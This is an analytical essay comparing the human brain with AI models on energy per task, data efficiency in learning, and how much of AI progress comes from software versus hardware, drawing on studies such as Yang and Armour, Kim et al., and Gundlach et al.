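Changing the hardware had a smaller effect. Yang and Armour ran the middle-sized models on four platforms, and energy use ranged from 0.5 to 2.2 times that of the reference card. The models' ranking by energy use hardly changed (the correlation was 0.99, where 1 means an identical order).

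These results favour software, but by less than comparing 27 with 2.2 suggests. The least efficient platform used about four times as much energy as the most efficient, and a typical setup would cut its energy use by roughly the same factor by switching models. Some of that hardware difference comes from which parts the sensors measure. The most efficient platform, a small desktop machine, used 0.61 times the energy of the reference card when the sensor covered only its graphics processor, but 1.03 times once the researchers included its memory and the rest of the package.

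Memory could also make hardware matter more. When two large models didn't fit in a chip's fast memory and had to fetch connection strengths from slower memory, they used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token as Yang and Armour would otherwise have expected.

All six platforms use Nvidia graphics chips, so the study cannot show how a neuromorphic chip would perform. It does show that the choice among recent graphics chips matters less than the choice among recent models. Chung and colleagues found a similarly modest effect for a new generation of chips. At equal speed, Nvidia's B200 used a median of 35 percent less energy on language models than the older H100, though the H100 used less energy in 9 of 72 comparisons.

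Two design choices account for much of the difference in energy use between models. The first is how much of the network the model uses for each token. Chung and colleagues compared two Qwen models with about the same number of connections. The one that used all its connections at once needed 3.6 times as much energy per token as the one that used about 3 billion of its 30 billion. The second is how much the model writes before it answers. In Yang and Armour's tests, switching reasoning on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. Scores fell in eight of the 44 pairs they compared, partly because long answers hit the length limit.

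Yang and Armour found that newer models scored higher, but they found no clear trend in energy used per point scored. This is weak evidence because their data included few models from before mid-2025, but it is consistent with developers using efficiency gains to raise scores rather than to reduce energy use.

### A mathematics contest

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, allows a direct comparison between machines and people. Among the 29 setups that solved at least 80 percent of its problems, the graphics chips used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer. (A watt-hour is 3,600 joules.) OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used the least energy, and GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, used the most.

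Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, so a 20-watt brain uses 60 watt-hours over the whole contest, or 4 watt-hours per problem. A contestant who solves 12 problems, which is also 80 percent, uses 5 watt-hours per correct answer, while one who solves five uses 12 watt-hours per correct answer.

Comparing only the brain and the chip leaves out other energy that each needs to do the work. A contestant's brain depends on her body, and her whole body uses about 100 watts. A chip needs a server, cooling, and spare machines for busy periods. Yang and Armour cite measurements by Google in which total energy was about 1.7 times what the active chips used.

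| Watt-hours per correct answer | Cheapest model | Most expensive model | Contestant with 12 right | Contestant with 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only, brain only | 1.5 | 50 | 5 | 12 |
| Whole data centre, whole body | 2.6 | 85 | 25 | 60 |

The cheapest model uses less energy than the stronger contestant in every combination, by a factor of between two and 17. The most expensive model always uses more than she does, even if the comparison counts her whole body and only its chips. The choice of model makes a difference of 33 times, much more than either adjustment. (Some of that is hardware, since the two models ran on different machines.)

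This result also depends on batching. Yang and Armour found that serving one person at a time used 6.6 times as much energy on average as batching. If the same were true of the model that used the least energy, its 1.5 watt-hours would become about 10, twice what the stronger contestant's brain uses. This is only a rough estimate because they tested other models on a different machine.

The second premise has already largely come true for this task. Some machines have matched the brain's energy use, and others are within about a factor of ten of it. All of them run on ordinary graphics chips.

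### What should count?

Counting all the energy the contestant's brain used during the three hours is debatable, because it would have used most of that energy even if she had been resting. Olin-Ammentorp argues that the total should include the energy for seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive, because these are not optional. That is reasonable when deciding whether to give a job to a person or a machine, but less reasonable as a test of the first premise, which covers only statistical inference.

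The contestant's brain would match the model that used the least energy if only 30 percent of the brain's energy counted as work on the mathematics problem. For plain conversation, the share would have to fall to 5 percent for the brain to match Qwen 3 32B in its largest batch. Nobody knows the right share for either task, so either the brain or the model could easily turn out to use less energy on mathematics. The finding that the model uses less energy in conversation is harder to overturn.

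These figures also leave out training, for both people and machines. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that an answer from a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Estimates for producing the answer alone are around 0.3 watt-hours. Development might therefore double the energy per answer for a popular chatbot, which wouldn't change its order of magnitude. The final training run is a small part of development, because companies use many times as much computing on experiments and on models they never release. How much learning a person or a machine needs is a separate question.

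Matching the quality of human and machine work is harder than putting their energy use on the same basis. Joules per word can make a model look more efficient when it rambles. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) splits the energy of a request into a fixed part and a part that grows with each token. A longer answer spreads the fixed part over more tokens, so the energy per token can fall while the total rises. Energy per correct answer avoids this problem, but it works only where someone can mark the answers. If a person has to check a machine's work, the energy used in checking should be counted too. Ten minutes of checking takes a 20-watt brain 3.3 watt-hours, which is more than the lowest-energy model uses to solve a contest problem.

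Vision looks different from text. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, lists 0.0079 watt-hours, or 28 joules, for classifying one image. A person who takes half a second to name what is in a picture uses 10 joules. But the 28 joules come from a study that processed images one at a time, and little of that energy can have gone into arithmetic. A program like ResNet-152 needs 1e10 operations per image, which would take about 0.003 joules on a chip that performs 3.5 trillion operations per joule.

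Classifying a picture is also a small part of what people do with their eyes. AI models still misread scenes that people find easy. Chung and colleagues found that adding images to a request raised the energy general-purpose models used per token by a factor of 1.1 to 5.2, and adding video raised it by a factor of 1.3 to 15. The brain processes a continuous stream of images within its 20 watts, along with everything else it does. It may well still use less energy than machines for the same visual work, but no measurement in these studies compares the two at equal reliability.

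### Frontier models and long tasks

The companies that run the most capable models rarely publish energy figures, and outsiders cannot measure the energy use directly. Bahi collected 134 estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them to include the energy used by the server and the data centre's cooling. The table converts three of the adjusted estimates into the time a person would take to use the same energy.

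| Task | Watt-hours (range) | Brain at 20 watts | Whole body at 100 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer with reasoning | 4.7 (1.1–34) | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 (60–290) | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

A short chat answer in Bahi's database has 250 to 500 tokens. At Olin-Ammentorp's two tokens per word, an answer that takes 0.34 watt-hours uses between 5 and 10 joules per word, about the same as a speaking brain. The popular assistants therefore don't have the twentyfold advantage of Qwen 3 32B, probably because they run larger models on less fully loaded machines and because the 0.34 watt-hour figure includes more of the data centre.

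The chat figure is fairly reliable. Five independent estimates for the main chat systems differ by at most a factor of 1.8. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) calculated a median of 0.31 watt-hours per answer for large models. They also estimated that answers 15 times as long would take 3.91 watt-hours, close to Bahi's figure for reasoning.

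But typical answers no longer account for most of the energy. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most energy-intensive 10 percent of requests use about 60 percent of the electricity. Coding agents are among the most energy-intensive uses. An agent works in many steps, running commands and reading the results, and at each step the model rereads everything it has seen so far. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents' coding tasks use orders of magnitude more tokens than chat, and that most of the cost comes from what the model reads rather than what it writes.

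The 150 watt-hours in the table come from one heavy user. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and used an estimated 170 kilowatt-hours, an average of 3 kilowatt-hours a day.

Hausfather's brain would use 0.16 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour working day. His agents break even only if they do the work of about 19 people, or about four if the comparison counts the energy used by the whole body. That is possible on a day when several agents analyse large datasets in parallel, but he also used them to make games with his daughter. Without a record of how long people would have taken to do the same tasks, we can't tell whether the agents or people would use less energy.

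Other users' agents consume much less than Hausfather's. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated that a typical session used 41 watt-hours, compared with about 600 for Hausfather's. Most of the difference comes from how they used the agents, since Hausfather's session processed about ten million tokens and Couch's about 600,000.

Even when the number of tokens is known, the energy used is uncertain. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, recorded 752 tasks that one engineer gave to Claude Code over ten weeks. Almost 95 percent of the tokens were text that the model had already processed and was reading back from stored intermediate results. An estimate that leaves out this rereading gives about 10 kilowatt-hours for the whole period, or 13 watt-hours per task. One that includes it gives about 250 kilowatt-hours, or 330 watt-hours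 per task. A 20-watt brain would use as much energy as the average task in about 40 minutes by the first estimate and almost 17 hours by the second.

The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because reading stored results does use energy. But neither method has been shown to be accurate on such long texts, and the one that gives the higher figure was calibrated on requests about a hundredth as long.

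The energy use of agents that run on a person's own computer is easier to measure. *AgentStop* (2026) found that a small local agent used only about 3 watt-hours on each coding task it failed to solve, which is what a brain uses in nine minutes.

Large savings may be available without new chips. Vartziotis and colleagues calculated that the engineer could have cut the higher estimate by about 60 percent by starting each task in a fresh conversation, so that the model had less earlier text to process.

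## Do machines learn from data as efficiently as people?

A child grows up with perhaps a hundred million words of language, while companies train today's language models on trillions. By this measure, people learn far more efficiently than machines. This seems to support Cannell's first premise, but a comparison with today's machines isn't enough to show that the brain is on the frontier.

Learning is the weaker half of the premise, because physics sets no known minimum on the data needed to learn. *Brain Efficiency* is mostly about heat, wires and synapses, but Cannell also argues that the brain's circuits are close to the best possible and that the brain is data-efficient, meaning it gains a lot of skill from a given amount of data. His evidence comes mainly from vision and games.

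### Few steps, many operations

A person can recognise a complicated scene in 0.1 to 1 second. Neurons need about 10 milliseconds to collect a few spikes and pass on a result, so recognition takes only 10 to 100 sequential steps. Cannell concludes that the brain uses nearly the fewest steps possible.

Cannell also argues that the brain's circuits are compact. The first visual area of the cortex responds to edges and other simple patterns, and a mathematical theory called sparse coding explains why these patterns describe natural images efficiently. Artificial networks develop similar detectors when they learn from natural images. The cortex can learn to process sound if it receives input from the ears instead of the eyes, so Cannell thinks efficiency in vision is good evidence of efficiency in general.

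The brain can perform many operations in a few steps, because billions of neurons can work during each step. At 1e14 operations a second, it performs 5e13 in half a second. ResNet-152, the image program in Carlsmith's example, needs 1e10 to label a picture. Even if only a hundredth of the brain's operations went into naming the picture, that would be fifty times as many as the program uses. This doesn't prove that the brain wastes operations, because it gets more out of a glance than a label, but it does show that the number of steps can't settle how efficient the brain is.

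The similarity between brains and artificial networks is even weaker evidence about how efficiently they learn from data. Two learners can end up with the same edge detectors after seeing very different numbers of pictures. A cortex that can learn to process any sense is flexible, but it may not learn each one from as few examples as possible.

### Pictures and games

Cannell's figures for vision come from ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled pictures. An answer counts as correct if the right label is among five guesses. Untrained people score about 75 percent and trained people up to 95 percent. The best programs reached 95 percent in about 2017, and by 2021 the best one scored around 99 percent using all the labels. Another program matched human experts using a tenth of the labels, about 100 per category, after first learning from unlabelled pictures. A person would need about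 40 hours to see those 100,000 labelled pictures once, at a second or two each.

At one image a second, a person has seen perhaps a billion images by the age of 32, almost all without labels. Cannell concludes that machines had arguably caught up with the brain's data efficiency in vision. He adds that machines have an advantage because an artificial network can apply the same connection strengths to every part of an image, which a brain can hardly do.

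His evidence from the board game Go is weaker than he thought. He estimates that a professional plays 4,000 games a year for ten years, or 40,000 in all. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached champion level after about 400,000 games, ten times as many. According to Cannell, its successor AlphaZero needed only 40,000, the same as the professional. He gets this from about 100,000 training updates of 4,000 positions each, which he multiplies to 4 million positions. The correct product is 400 million. At his rate of 100 positions per game, that makes 4 million games, a hundred times the professional's total. (The number of different games could be lower, because training can use the same position more than once.)

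Cannell himself saw that the programs learned less from imagined moves than people do. Before each move, they examine at least ten times as many possible continuations as a person does. If they learned as much from each step of thought as a brain does, he reasoned, they should reach human level in about five minutes, a million times faster than the ten years a person usually takes. AlphaZero took about 30 hours. Another program, EfficientZero, learned to play Atari video games at human level from two hours of play, but it made up for the short experience with a huge number of imagined situations.

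Cannell's theoretical argument doesn't show that machines learn from data as efficiently as people either. He says an ideal learner considers many possible models of the world at once and discards about half of them with each bit of evidence. How many it can consider depends on its computing power, so its errors should fall in a regular way as computing power grows. Deep learning follows this pattern, and he infers that brains and deep learning are both in the best possible class of learners. But two learners can be in the same class even if one always needs a thousand times as much data as the other.

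### Words or bits?

Language is where Cannell conceded a significant gap. He compared GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with an older adult:

| | Words | Bits of information, including images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1e11 | 1e12 |
| Older adult | 1e10 | 1e15 |

GPT-3 was trained on ten times as many words as an adult encounters, but the adult takes in a thousand times as much information because of vision. Cannell assumes a lifetime has about ten billion moments of perception, with 100,000 bits for the image in each.

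His word count is high because it assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. Researchers who study learning from realistic amounts of language use 10 million or 100 million words. GPT-3 trained on a thousand times as many words as a person receives, if the person's total is 100 million. Current models typically train on trillions of words, at least 10,000 times as many as a child receives, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

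Cannell suggested several reasons why the comparison favours people. A child can connect the word "cup" with something she sees and holds, while GPT-3 had to learn its meaning from other words. People also choose what to pay attention to and learn simple things first, and much of the internet text used to train GPT-3 is repetitive or worthless.

These points are reasonable, but it's hard to say how much of the gap they explain. Most of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people born blind learn to speak fluently, so the extra data from vision can't be essential for grammar. The simple language adults use with children doesn't seem to explain the gap either. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve models' grammar.

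A child may also learn quickly because evolution has built in some of what it would otherwise have to learn. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that a language model trained on only as much text as a child receives depends mostly on built-in biases, which come from sources such as its design and starting state. The same could be true of children.

A child can inherit only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold 6 billion bits. By Cannell's figures, the brain's synapses store about 1e15 bits, more than 100,000 times as many, so genes can't set each connection. They can still provide a wiring plan, rules for learning and an interest in faces and voices. If these account for much of a child's advantage, the brain's method of learning is less remarkable than the word counts suggest, but engineers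 would still have to find equally good built-in biases for machines.

### A lifetime of learning in operations

Counting operations avoids the choice between words and bits. With Carlsmith's middle estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s and 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, a person's learning takes:

**1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP**

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the same figure and assumes that training a future GPT-6 would take 1e29 FLOP, 100,000 times that amount.

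The training runs that companies have disclosed are much smaller. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. The discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this includes the later stages of training, though one commenter noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP.

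The comparison depends heavily on how much computing the brain does:

| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 1e9 seconds | A model trained with 1e26 FLOP used | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 10,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 100 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | the same amount | 5 times as much |

If the top of Carlsmith's range is right, leading models already learn with about as many operations as a person. In the middle of the range, the gap is two or three orders of magnitude, rather than the five that Forethought assumed. Both results compare learners with different skills. A language model learns more languages and facts than anyone could in a lifetime, but a person also learns to cook, drive and look after a baby.

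Comparing energy use doesn't depend on Carlsmith's range. A 20-watt brain uses 2e10 joules in 1e9 seconds, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. If each training operation takes 2.4e-12 joules, as Qwen 3 32B's operations did in its largest batch, then 1e26 operations take 2.4e14 joules, 12,000 times as much as the brain. At the 1e13 operations per joule that Forethought gives for current chips, the ratio falls to 500. The true ratio is probably in between, because chips rarely reach their best efficiency. Training a single model therefore takes far more energy than training a single person, though that energy is spread across the model's many users.

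By these figures, the brain also uses more computation per word than a model does. Dividing 1e24 FLOP by 100 million words gives 1e16 FLOP per word, while a model trained with 1e26 FLOP on a trillion words uses 1e14. The hundredfold difference is only rough, because much of the brain's computation goes to seeing and moving. Still, it suggests that machines could learn from less text by using more computation on each sentence.

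### Getting more out of the same text

The simplest way to get more from a limited amount of text is to train on it repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as training on new text, but further passes helped less and less.

The BabyLM challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, asks researchers to train better language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round with a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The standard tracks allow ten passes over the text but set no limit on FLOP, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). In 2025, the model that won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling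 in hidden words, and it adjusted which words to hide during training. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with the usual task of predicting the next word, so the model could learn from the same sentence in more than one way.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how much a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. They measured loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. With the standard method, more passes over the data or a larger network eventually raised the loss, because the models began to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that apply to other text.

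The remedy was surprisingly simple. Training usually includes weight decay, a steady pull on every connection strength towards zero that discourages memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, larger networks kept improving along a curve:

**loss = 0.05 ÷ N^1.02 + 3.43**

Here N is the number of connections in billions. The formula gives a loss of about 3.60 for 300 million connections and 3.47 for 1.4 billion, but no network, however large, can get below 3.43 this way.

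Kim and colleagues then trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Three networks of 300 million connections each beat the 3.43 limit. One explanation is that each network learns different patterns, depending on its random starting point and the order of the text. They estimated by extrapolation that, with an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size, the method would match the standard one with 5.17 times less data. Some of the gain is available in practice, since a single small network trained to imitate eight of them kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging. In a separate test, they trained existing models further on mathematical text, and averaging with 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training with 73 billion.

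Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further under the rules of Slowrun, a contest that allows 100 million tokens and as much computing as entrants like. Their method has three parts:

1. Training alternates between large and small adjustments to a network with 1.8 billion connections. After every two passes they save a copy, and the next round of large adjustments pushes the network towards a different solution.
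2. After a warm-up, each new copy also learns to imitate the one before it. The earlier copy's probabilities for wrong words carry useful information, for example about which words are similar.
3. A small set of unused text determines how much weight each copy gets when they make predictions together.

Data efficiency in the next table means how many times more text an ordinary training recipe would need for the same loss.

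| Method | Passes over the text | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks trained separately | 256 | 3.048 | about 10 times |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | about 12 times |
| q0, longer training | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9 times |

Judged by average score on three question-answering tests, the last version was 16 times as data-efficient. These gains are large but would close only part of a 10,000-fold gap. Further gains are also getting harder, since nearly four times as many passes through the data raised the figure only from 12 to 12.9. The best version correctly answered 49 percent of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. It trained on 100 million tokens, well within the number of words a child encounters, and many children would score higher.

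Low loss is also only part of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training. But loss doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn by trial and error to solve science problems and write code.

Learning from less data can take more energy, and the first premise is about energy. Training q0 takes 960 passes' worth of computing, while a network of the same size that read 12.9 times as much text once would need about 13. The most accurate version of q0 also runs 128 copies for every prediction, though 16 did almost as well. If the brain learns from few words by processing each one heavily, its data efficiency may be little evidence of its energy efficiency.

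These experiments still use far less computation than a brain. Training takes roughly six operations per connection for each token, so the longest q0 run used about 1e21 FLOP, a thousandth of the middle estimate for a human lifetime. Nobody has published a test of what a machine could learn from as many words as a child hears, using as much computation as a child's brain.

### How much better than a brain could a learner be?

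Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that a learner could be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than a person, measured by the computation needed to reach a given ability. Their reasons, as listed by Forethought, are that people could learn from better data, that brains have to meet biological constraints that machines don't, and that evolution searched blindly. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

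The brain has too little experience for its size, according to a standard rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing. The rule, which Kim and colleagues cite, is 20 tokens for each connection. The brain has 200 trillion synapses and ten billion moments of perception, or 20,000 connections for each moment. If a moment counts as a token, that's 400,000 times as many connections as the rule recommends. A smaller network with more data could reach the same ability with less computing.

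But an animal can't get a thousand lifetimes of experience, and Kim and colleagues' results show that a larger network can learn more from the same data. A large brain may therefore be a good design for a learner with little data. Cannell even thought the brain's size matched its data well, because a lifetime of perception supplies about 1e15 bits, roughly as many as the synapses can store. The argument shows that a machine with plenty of text could need less computing than a brain, but not that a machine could learn more than a brain from one lifetime of data.

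Someone who studies 1,300 hours a year for 15 years spends about 7 percent of 1e9 seconds studying, so making better use of time by cutting out everything else would save a factor of 14 at most. It would save less if play and everyday life teach things that study depends on. Davidson and Houlden also allow a factor of 3 to 300 for better-quality data. That is plausible, since a good textbook teaches more per word than most conversations, but it may partly double-count the gain from better use of time, because studying largely means replacing poor data with good.

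A biological brain can't copy its connections into another brain, so people have to pass on what they know at a few words a second. A brain also can't easily reuse one set of connection strengths across the whole field of view, as Cannell acknowledged. Machines routinely do both. How much computing this saves depends on the task, and copying saves the most when many machines need the same skill.

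Differences between people are good evidence that the typical brain isn't the best possible. Some people learn mathematics or languages much faster than others, though their brains are similar in size and energy use. Evolution also selected brains for survival and reproduction, not for recent skills such as reading. Neither fact shows how much better a brain could be, however. An exceptional student who learns ten times as fast as her classmates would account for only one of the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

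The least certain part of the estimate is a factor of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm. Davidson and Houlden got this range by asking people with relevant expertise to guess. When a critic asked why the range stopped at 30 rather than at 300 or 3 million, Davidson agreed that this part was especially ungrounded and that he had probably understated the uncertainty.

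## How much of AI's progress came from software and how much from hardware?

Since 2023, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year. The cost of training a leading model has also been growing about 3.5-fold a year. The gain from better software is much less certain. Estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, so software could be a minor contributor or the main source of progress.

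Cannell expected clever hardware or software to bring machines close to the brain's efficiency. Bigger budgets are a third factor, and they have added far more computing power than better chips have.

### Chips, spending and software

Researchers combine all three in a quantity called effective compute, which is the number of operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software relative to a base year. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the operations, it triples effective compute.

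**yearly growth in effective compute = chip gain × spending gain × software gain**

The first two rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year and training costs by a factor of 3.5. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* used a factor of three a year for software. Two months later, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho raised his best guess to ten and gave an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. One year's growth is then 1.49 × 3.5 × 3 ≈ 16 with the older figure and 1.49 × 3.5 × 10 ≈ 52 with the newer one.

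Because the factors multiply, the table works out each one's share by counting doublings. A threefold gain is about 1.6 doublings, for example.

| Software gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from better chips | Share from spending | Share from software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 17% | 53% | 30% |
| 3 times | 16 times | 14% | 46% | 40% |
| 10 times | 52 times | 10% | 32% | 58% |
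| 50 times | 260 times | 7% | 23% | 70% |

Better chips contributed least in every row of the table. Other data also show that companies have relied more on quantity than on quality. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 and found that the speed of each chip rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the company's computing power grew about fourfold each year, so each watt delivered only about a third more computing than the year before.

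Some of this growth comes from longer training runs and can't continue for long. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects training runs for leading models to reach that length around 2027.

Spending also doesn't support the second premise, because buying more chips doesn't lower the energy per task. If only chips and software count, software contributed more even if it improved by just a factor of three a year, a rate that gives it nearly three times as many doublings as chips.

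### What does a fixed score cost?

Researchers usually measure software progress by comparing how much computing it took in different years to train a model to a given level of ability. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about as much computing as GPT-3, which is five years older, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Ho uses the scores of similar models to estimate how much more computing the old methods would have needed to catch up, and gets a software gain of two to five times a year.

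This method's weakness is that few models have public training compute. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with a similar score and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to an implausible 244-million-fold gain (5^12) in a year.

A larger dataset and a statistical model can smooth out such accidents. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues published an analysis of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed for a given performance had halved every eight months, and that software had become about 22,000 times as efficient over the whole period. Moore's law, the long-running trend of transistor counts on chips doubling about every two years, gives only a 32-fold gain in ten years. For a while, this comparison was the best evidence that software mattered much more than chips.

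The analysis assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that the developers with the most computing power probably also have the best methods, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse in a statistical model. He calculated that the true rate of software progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho now calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With newer data, the 95 percent range for his 2024 estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

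Similar numbers from different sources can give false confidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months. One is the 2024 analysis, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the third concerns the price of using models rather than the computing needed to train them.

A high estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least training compute. Catching up can take much less compute than getting there first, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with 3 percent of its training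 compute. But the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the original.

### Rebuilding the old models

If software really improved 22,000-fold, researchers should be able to find the inventions responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for them by training models with old and new methods and comparing the results.

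They started with a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 3.6 million connections. They replaced one modern part at a time with an older version and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. No single change made more than a twofold difference. The newer way of representing word order cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer formula for each artificial neuron's output cut it by a factor of 1.17. Changing how the size of the training adjustments varies over time made less than a 5 percent difference.

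The gains didn't multiply either. Multiplying the separately measured gains from four of the changes would give a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues undid all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it.

Next they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. In these small models, all the changes from LSTM to modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9-fold. Published estimates suggested another factor of 2 from using only part of the network for each token, 3 from better data and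 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into tokens:

**7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76**

That left a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing factor appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes, with up to 29 million connections. The loss of each design fell along a curve:

**loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)**

Here C is the number of FLOP used in training, and 1.9 is the loss that remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The modern transformer had an A of 86.2 and an α of 0.093, and the LSTM had an A of 39.7 and an α of 0.067. The larger α means the transformer benefits more from extra compute. When a transformer's training compute rises tenfold, an LSTM's must rise by a factor of 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about 24, to match the transformer's loss. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase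 in its compute.

How developers divide computing between model size and data also matters more at large scale. Under a rule published in 2020, a developer with ten times as much computing would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Under a better rule from 2022, nicknamed Chinchilla, the developer would make the model 2.8 times larger and use 3.5 times as much text. The two rules give similar results at about 1e20 FLOP, but the older rule's disadvantage grows as training runs get larger.

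Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a leading model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3e22 FLOP | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

(The paper's abstract gives a total of 6,930.) Better data and many small inventions could plausibly fill the remaining 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000. But at 1e16 FLOP, software may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. Over the same decade, the gain from software was therefore about a hundred times the gain from chips for a developer with a leading budget, but smaller than the gain from chips for one with a very small budget.

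The large numbers depend on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below a leading model in 2023. If the difference between the two values of α were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at 1e16 FLOP. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, since engineers have spent years learning to train large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more certain than the figure of 352.

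The study may even understate how much depends on scale. It treats the gain from using only part of a network for each token as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments in which this gain rose with computing power, to sevenfold at 1e22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 1e20 FLOP in another.

### Who gets the credit?

When a software gain depends on the amount of hardware, software's share of progress depends on whether one counts software or hardware first. Suppose a laboratory goes from an LSTM trained with 1e16 FLOP to the software of 2023 and 1.3e22 FLOP. Its training compute grows by a factor of 1.3 million. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, better software multiplies that by 3,360, so effective compute grows by a factor of about 4 billion.

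If the laboratory updates its software first, the new software adds a factor of 20 and accounts for 13 percent of the doublings, and the larger computer appears to provide the rest. If the laboratory buys the larger computer first, the new software adds a factor of 3,360 and accounts for 37 percent. The final system is the same in either order. The software's contribution differs by a factor of 168 because that part of the gain requires both the new software and the larger computer.

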